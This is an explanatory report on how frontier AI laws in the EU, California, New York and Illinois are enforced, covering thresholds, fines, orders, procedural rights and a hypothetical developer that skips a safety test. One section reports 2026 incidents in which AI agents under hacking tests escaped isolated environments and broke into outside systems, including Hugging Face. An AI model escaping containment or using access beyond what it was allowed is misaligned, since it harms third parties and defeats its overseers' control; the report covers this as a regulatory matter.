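# Enforcing frontier AI rules: fines, market exclusion, and the funding and staffing of regulators

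## What does enforcing a rule against a frontier AI developer involve?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and serve as the base for many other products. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require them to manage the dangers of their models, disclose how they do so and report serious incidents. To enforce these laws, a public authority has to detect a violation, prove it and impose a consequence that withstands legal challenge.

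### Which companies the laws cover

A company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, and lawmakers have mostly settled this by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as multiplications). Compute is a rough stand-in for ability, since more of it has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

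The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations, combined with an ability to generate language, images or video. A model below that threshold can still qualify, and one above it can fall outside the tier (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

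The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Under the classification rule, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

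California and New York set a compute threshold ten times higher. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures, according to the National Law Review, and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the company is headquartered.

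These thresholds leave gaps. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls in the EU's upper tier but outside California's statute. A young company with enormous computing power and little revenue is a frontier developer in California and must publish reports and disclose incidents, but the statute's civil penalty applies only to large developers. The compute figure also comes from the developer's own records. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify them.

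### What a developer can do wrong

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the EU's heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties add to those that apply to general-purpose models more widely, which include technical documentation and a summary of the training content, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

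California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it decides to release a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

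California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, and New York within 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

The EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 that details how a provider can meet the Act's duties, including those for models with systemic risk. A company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists, while one that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

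### One breach, from discovery to sanction

An invented company, Larkfield, has yearly revenue of $2 billion and a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In its published framework, Larkfield promises to test before every release whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The test takes six weeks. A rival has just launched a competing product, and Larkfield releases its model in Europe and the United States without running the test.

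Enforcement requires someone to notice the violation. An outsider cannot directly see that a company skipped a test, so the authority relies on indirect evidence. The result may be missing from Larkfield's published risk summary, unless the company filled the gap with results from an older model. An employee may also speak up, and California bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for addressing these risks who report a violation to the Attorney General. Otherwise, the breach may come to light only after someone has misused the model.

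Legislators seem to have given little thought to detecting breaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 127 prohibitions on AI uses, abilities or outcomes and found that 56 percent had nothing on who would detect a breach. Most of the rest relied on the regulated company to monitor itself.

Investigators must then prove the violation, which requires the test logs, the internal messages and probably access to the model. Larkfield will answer that the new model closely resembles the old one, so the earlier results carry over. In the EU, the question is then whether reusing those results counts as an evaluation that reflects "the state of the art", a phrase on which experts can honestly disagree. California's Attorney General faces the narrower question of whether Larkfield did what it promised in its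 own framework. A breach is easier to prove when the promise is specific, which gives a cautious company a reason to make vague promises. If Larkfield's report implied that the test took place, the Attorney General could also allege a false statement, although the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The authority next has to choose a sanction. Larkfield has already skipped the test, and its untested model is still on sale. A sanction that addresses one of these problems may not address the other.

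The authority must be able to defend its choice in court. In the EU, the Commission decides first, and the company can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. In California, the Attorney General must sue and win before there is any penalty. Either process can take long enough for Larkfield to replace the model in question.

Last, the sanction has to take effect. Collecting money from a company with customers and assets in the territory is fairly simple. An order to run the test is harder to enforce, because someone with the right skills must check that Larkfield ran it properly. If the authority has ordered the model off the market, it must confirm that customers can no longer reach it, including through other companies' products. The same few specialists may have to read the logs, answer Larkfield's experts in court and inspect the repair, so a shortage of technical staff weakens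 enforcement at several points.

### Four kinds of sanction, and which to use first

| Sanction | What it does | In Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for past conduct | Makes the company pay for a breach that has already happened | A fine for releasing the model untested |
| Order to change conduct | Makes the company do something or reduce a risk | An instruction to test the model and repair its safeguards |
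| Market exclusion | Stops the company offering the model in a territory | Withdrawal until the test is complete |
| Personal liability | Puts the consequence on a named individual | A penalty for the executive who approved the release |

A fine alone leaves the untested model in use. An order removes the danger but may cost Larkfield little more than the test it should have run anyway, so a company facing nothing worse would lose little by waiting to be caught. Exclusion immediately protects people in the territory, but it also harms customers who did nothing wrong. Personal liability gives the individual who signs off on a release a personal reason to comply, when they might otherwise treat a fine as the company's problem. The California statute does not impose personal liability in this case, because its civil penalty falls on the developer as a company.

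*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how a regulator should move between sanctions. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and at the top suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

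The argument is that the levels support one another. Punishing every company is expensive and breeds resentment in those that would have complied if asked, but relying only on persuasion lets less scrupulous companies stall. Persuasion works on a reluctant company because both sides know what the regulator will do next if it fails. A regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely dare to do so, and the company knows this, so the regulator needs the middle steps as much as the top one.

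In Larkfield's case the regulator would start with a meeting. If the company ran the test within weeks, the matter could end there; if it stalled, the regulator would increase the pressure. The EU's rules roughly follow this pattern. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests any measure. The requests range from complying with certain duties, to mitigating a serious risk, to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. California has fewer steps. Officials can talk to a developer, but for breaches of the duties described above, SB 53 itself provides only a lawsuit for a civil penalty, with no intermediate step and no stronger sanction.

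Using the pyramid also depends on the regulator having time to escalate gradually. That is a reasonable assumption for late paperwork, but much less so if the skipped test concerned biological weapons, because the first serious failure could be irreversible. A regulator with good evidence of such a danger would have reason to start near the top.

### Who can act on what a test finds

Several governments have set up expert bodies to test advanced models, but testing a model does not in itself give a government power over the company that made it. Schwab and colleagues examined how often the law combines the two. Their August 2026 working paper covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts in each jurisdiction for provisions on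 risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and recorded where rules were absent as well as where they existed. They used an AI model to help extract and translate passages, checked its suggestions against the originals, and asked outside experts to review the results for each jurisdiction. The dataset contains 101 legal and policy documents with 382 relevant provisions.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot compel a change. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law, and 90 of the 136 allow or require self-assessment by a system's developer or user.

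The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so the finding has no bearing on what an American attorney general can do. It also doesn't mean that the other ten jurisdictions are powerless, because a separate regulator could act on an institute's results if the law connected the two, though Schwab and colleagues found that it rarely does. They chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, and excluded defence and national security. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU's system come out as the most complete.

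The draft is also inconsistent about Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations, but its detailed findings include Article 30 of Korea's AI law as such a requirement.

The largest limit is that the researchers coded the content of texts, not what officials and companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies there read ministry guidance as an order, which coding for legal force would not reveal. Conversely, the AI Office's powers may matter less in practice than the coding suggests if it lacks the people and money to use them, which the coding doesn't measure.

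## What can the European Union do to a developer that breaks its rules?

The AI Office can act on what a test finds because Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act give the European Commission direct powers over providers of general-purpose models. Recital 162, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, justifies having a single supervisor as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. The Commission can question a provider, examine its model, order changes and impose fines. Some of these steps depend on an earlier one, but the Commission can fine a company without first taking all the others.

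Providers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company can therefore be fined over a newer model while an older one it still sells is in its grace period. The firm advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record their reasoning.

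### How a case starts

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative or at the request of a national market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. Downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own products, have a legal right to complain. Their complaint must set out the facts, the provisions involved and why they believe the provider breached them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does not accept anonymous complaints, and a small firm has reason to hesitate before openly accusing the developer whose model its product runs on. People who work with or for a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. In Larkfield's case, that could include an engineer who knew about the skipped test.

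The AI Office prefers to talk with providers before taking any formal step. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". In these talks, which began in 2025, the AI Office discusses with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and answers their questions about the rules. The talks need no legal trigger, and no article of the Act penalises a company for staying away. A company that does so still risks formal action, because the AI Office may use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

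### Demanding information

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must already keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can do this without evidence of a breach. The panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

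The provider must supply what the Commission asks for. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider stays responsible for any errors. Larkfield would have to hand over its test logs or admit that it has none. A false answer would be a second breach, and probably easier to prove than the first, because the Commission would only have to compare the reply with the facts, without experts debating what counts as adequate testing.

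### Examining the model

Documents show only what a company chose to record, so the AI Office will sometimes need to test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this in two situations, after the Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The first is when the information already gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The second, which applies only to models in the Act's upper tier, is when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

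The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it requests, or by further means, including source code. Ordinary customer access is a poor basis for a safety test because the provider can limit its speed, filter the answers and watch what the tester types. To address these problems, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission set minimum speed and capacity and ask for the model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, where the test's integrity and confidentiality require it.

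Independent experts may carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months. A past contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, but the provider can object to the appointment. The Commission also wants its own facilities. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, described work on secure test environments where officials could examine the most advanced models themselves.

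Refusing access is punishable in its own right. A provider with a perfectly safe model could receive a fine for keeping the evaluators out.

### Orders and binding promises

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. According to the European Commission's text, the conditions vary with the measure. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and the appointment of an EU representative. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, without such an evaluation.

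The first of these powers does not mention Article 55, which sets heavier duties for models with systemic risk. On the wording alone, the Commission could not order Larkfield to run the biological-weapons test that it skipped. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or take the much harsher step of restricting the model, which Article 93 requires only to be "necessary and appropriate". It could also fine Larkfield for breaching Article 55 and expect the company to run the test to avoid another fine. Nobody has reported a decision under Article 93 so far, and it is unclear how strictly the courts would interpret this wording.

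A provider can sometimes avoid an order by offering commitments. Unlike the informal compliance talks, a structured dialogue is tied to a particular formal step, which may be a demand for information or access, or a measure. The AI Office may hold the dialogue before taking that step. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, where companies promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

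Such a deal can produce a remedy without years of litigation, but it does not settle whether the company broke the law, so other developers learn less from the case. Christoph worries that vague, non-binding commitments would lead providers to conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

The implementing rules let the Commission reopen proceedings if a provider breaks a binding commitment or if the systemic risk changes significantly. But breaking a commitment is not on the list of breaches that carry a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, or prove the original infringement.

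### How large a fine can be

Published accounts of the maximum fine contradict one another. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, sets a single ceiling of 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
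- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range of up to 7 percent. Both figures seem to come from Article 99, which sets penalties for other breaches of the Act. Its 1 percent tier covers misleading a national authority or a certification body, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, and its 7 percent tier covers prohibited uses of AI. Neither figure applies to a company in its role as provider of a general-purpose model.

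The two parts of the ceiling are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Larkfield, with revenue of $2 billion, could be fined up to $60 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 percent of a year's revenue, though the fine would still have to be proportionate.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Signing the Code of Practice might therefore reduce a fine, but the law sets no fixed discount, and the Commission could also increase a signatory's fine for breaking its commitments.

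Article 101 refers to "periodic penalty payments" when it lists these factors. Such payments accumulate until a company obeys, but the article does not give the Commission the power to impose them. A provider that kept refusing access would probably face a larger fine, or a second one, rather than a daily charge.

### What the company can do in its defence

The Commission both investigates the case and decides it, so the provider's procedural rights matter a great deal. Under the implementing rules, opening proceedings is a separate step towards a possible fine, and the Commission can request information, test a model and request measures without taking that step. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if an infringement seems likely at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage.

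Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission may grant an extension if the provider gives good reasons. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and experts named by the provider can usually read the unredacted versions, provided they don't share the contents with the provider.

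These detailed rules cover fines, while a provider facing an order under Article 93 relies mainly on the general safeguards in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*. These come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which entitles a company to reasons for a measure, a chance to comment beforehand unless the matter is urgent, and information about how to appeal.

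A provider can't avoid a fine just by delaying. The Commission has five years to impose one, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court doesn't count. Larkfield could replace its untested model long before the case ended and still be fined for releasing it.

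The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A company that appeals therefore risks a larger fine. If a company challenges an order, the court would normally decide only whether to annul it.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models, although sources disagree about the date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the data protection lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August 2026. The briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, and some press coverage points to 1 September. Mätzler's date is the most credible, because his firm represents providers of these models and he cites the title printed on the requests.

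The later dates coincide with the Commission's public statements. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, wrote on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August that the Commission would take every step needed to make companies comply. The Commission confirmed the requests to journalists on Tuesday 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

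The Commission has not published the list of recipients. The questions on safety and security covered how providers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use after release. The questions on copyright and training data went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Mondaq briefing counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, using the same figure for both subjects together. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that Chinese firms were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

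Companies had to answer the requests, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. The word "simple" does matter elsewhere in the Act. According to Mondaq's briefing, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though it can be fined if it chooses to answer and gives false information. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models. A lawyer could point out that the warning in each request need only mention fines for bad answers, not for failing to answer, but that is a weak argument against the plain words of Article 101.

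### The case of OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious use of these powers so far arose from tests that went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. Several hundred AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, were involved. They exploited an unknown flaw in internal software, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

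Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. During cybersecurity tests, a configuration error at its testing partner Irregular gave Claude models access to the real internet instead of a simulation. The models broke into three organisations, mostly through weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin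 notes that her outlet had not verified this account.

The Commission sent the requests in October, two to each company. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received the answers on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Several outlets had reported an "investigation" in October, when the AI Office was still gathering information. By early December the Commission had announced neither formal proceedings nor a fine. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will do so despite American complaints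 that the EU uses its technology laws to target US firms.

### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong argument because the break-ins happened during tests. The Act contains two exclusions for research, which differ in strength. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A developer that intends to sell its model would struggle to rely on this exemption.

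The second exclusion is more useful to the companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, part of which appears in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the duties in Article 55 do not apply to it. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), adds that the provider must comply when it later places the model on the market, which suggests the duties start at release.

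A Commission official has accepted part of this argument. In a statement quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This position is appealing for practical reasons. Its weakness is that the definition depends on whether a provider has placed a model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it commercially. An agent that breaks into someone else's servers may do great harm in the EU even though nobody has supplied it to a customer there.

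The Commission has a better argument in the text itself. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of their models, as well as from their release and use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Lawmakers evidently meant at least some duties to begin before release. The Commission also counts loss of control and offensive hacking among the large-scale harms these providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

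The companies could answer that the duty to notify is an explicit exception, and that "development" in Article 55 refers to further work on models already on sale. A court would then have to decide whether a general definition outweighs a specific duty. The companies could also argue that if a failed test exposes a developer to fines, a cautious company that runs difficult tests takes on a legal risk that a careless rival avoids. But dangerous behaviour is likely to show up first in tests, and if the law did not cover them, the Commission would have to wait until customers had the model before it could act.

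Some of the dispute may depend on whether the model a company tested was already on sale in the EU, because the definition excludes models only before their release. The companies' signatures on the Code of Practice matter less here, because a voluntary code can influence the size of a fine but cannot bring a model within the scope of the Act.

The Commission could also build a case without claiming that the Act covers testing. Both companies sell other models in the EU and must assess the risks of those models. A break-in during a test is evidence of what a company's models can do and how well the company contains them. If a provider released a closely related model without considering that evidence, the Commission could challenge it under any reading of Article 55. Bloomberg's sources made a similar point, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal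 research. The October questions about how each company had since changed its risk assessments would help build such a case.

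## What can regulators in the United States and other countries do?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the authority closest to them is California's Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a breach of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's wording and added a higher maximum for repeat violations. The federal government has no statute for frontier models, although members of Congress have proposed several. Some of those proposals would let the federal government block a dangerous model, which none of the three states can do.

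### Three state laws compared

Under California's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send the state a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act lists the same four breaches, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a fifth, failing to commission a yearly independent audit.

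| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office handles filings | Attorney General; the emergency management agency handles filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
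| What counts as one violation | Four kinds of breach, with no unit defined | The same four, with no unit defined | The same four plus a missed audit, with no unit defined |
| Must a court impose the penalty? | Yes | Yes, except $1,000 a day for filing failures | Yes, except $1,000 a day for filing failures |
| Can private parties sue? | Only whistleblowers, over retaliation | Not under the Act | Not under the Act |
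| Can the state stop a release? | No such power in the statute | Only a filing condition, unrelated to safety | Only a filing condition, unrelated to safety |

In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large developers. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so the figures in the table are maximums, and a court could impose much less.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 than the one that became law. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million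 and $3 million, and the final penalty section does not mention injunctions. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest".

Illinois' bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and became law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois puts the penalties it collects into a fund for the Attorney General's court-ordered and voluntary settlements, whereas the California and New York penalty sections do not specify where the money goes.

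Private enforcement is almost absent. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under New York's or Illinois' act, though both leave other legal claims open. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. That argument matters little in a penalty case, because a developer can commit any of the listed breaches without causing harm, but it could matter a great deal if a victim sued under ordinary negligence law.

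California makes one exception, which allows employees to sue a developer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing, as Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees, but the law provides no further compensation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). An engineer at Larkfield who lost a well-paid job after reporting the skipped test would need another legal basis to recover the income.

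### How many violations did Larkfield commit?

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and none of the three statutes specifies how. Larkfield broke its own framework by skipping the promised test, which is one violation. If its published report implied that the test took place, the false statement could be a second. If the report also lacked a required summary of the risk assessment, the Attorney General could claim a third.

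In California, three violations would cost Larkfield up to $3 million. In New York, the total could be $7 million: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. Larkfield would argue that all three came from one release and that a "subsequent" violation means one committed after a court has already penalised the company. On that reading, the New York maximum is also $3 million. The EU's maximum for the same company is $60 million.

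A prosecutor might claim a separate violation for every day that the untested model stayed on sale, but New York's statute makes that difficult. Its next section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), charges $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a disclosure statement. A court would probably infer that lawmakers chose not to write a similar daily penalty for safety breaches. The same argument applies in Illinois, which copied the $1,000 charge.

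In New York and Illinois, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The state cannot refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of costs. The agencies can impose this charge themselves after notice and a hearing, which makes it the only penalty in the three laws that doesn't need a lawsuit.

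An Attorney General might still be able to stop a release. New York's has a general power, older than the RAISE Act, to seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. A developer that wants to avoid a public trial might also agree in a settlement to run the missing test or suspend a feature, even though the statute gives the state no right to demand either. But the size of the threatened penalty limits how much a developer would concede, and $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

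### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, so no other state could have imposed a penalty. There seems to have been no public report of a lawsuit under it by early December. That doesn't show that every developer complied. Incident reports go to the state in confidence, and California's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027, according to ZwillGen.

New York and California have both been preparing to do more. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, the National Law Review reports. A day later, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) lists among them safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to an emergency.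 The emergency measures would address the most obvious gap in SB 53, which lets the state receive a report of imminent danger but gives it no power to do anything about the model.

### What a daily fine would change

New York lawmakers have proposed a stricter successor, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply the current maximum fines to each day of a violation, up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for a later one. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, compared with $3 million under the existing law.

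The change would make delay more expensive for Larkfield. Its missing test takes six weeks. Suppose it starts the test on the day of release and sells the model in the meantime. Today it could owe New York at most $1 million for that breach, whether it finishes the test in six weeks or never. Under the bill it would owe up to $42 million for a first violation, and a further $1 million for every extra day. After 60 days, the total would reach the maximum the EU could impose on the same company. The daily fine would therefore serve partly as an order to change conduct, because the company could stop the charge only by complying.

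A daily fine would work better for some breaches than for others. A missing document or a late incident report has a clear first and last day. It is harder to say when a false statement ends, since it may remain online for months after anyone last read it. A daily fine could also grow very large if a breach stayed hidden. If Larkfield's skipped test was discovered after a year, the maximum for a first violation would be $365 million, or 18 percent of its yearly revenue. Larkfield would surely argue that a fine of that size violated the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. A court could avoid the question by imposing far less than the maximum.

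The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would include developers with little revenue, which the current penalties miss.

A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. The existing law penalises only the company, and in a large organisation the people who write a safety report may not know that a test was skipped. An executive who has to sign has a reason to ask for the test results first. The signature also gives investigators a named witness and makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody senior knew.

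American financial law has used this method since 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. PYMNTS mentions no equivalent personal penalty in RAISE Act 2.0. But knowingly filing a false document with a public office is already a crime in New York, so an officer who signed a report they knew was false could be prosecuted under existing law. Certification does less to prevent vague commitments, because an officer can truthfully certify that the company followed a framework that promised almost nothing.

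### What Washington can do without a new law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is conducting the main federal investigation. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). No complaint against any of them had been reported by early December.

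The FTC has a general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can't penalise a developer simply for building a dangerous model, but it could act if a company misled customers about its safety measures. This power is weak against a first deceptive practice, because the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek civil penalties only if the company later breaks that order. Those penalties exceed $50,000 per violation and can accumulate, so a developer under an FTC order faces a more serious threat than one that has never dealt with the agency.

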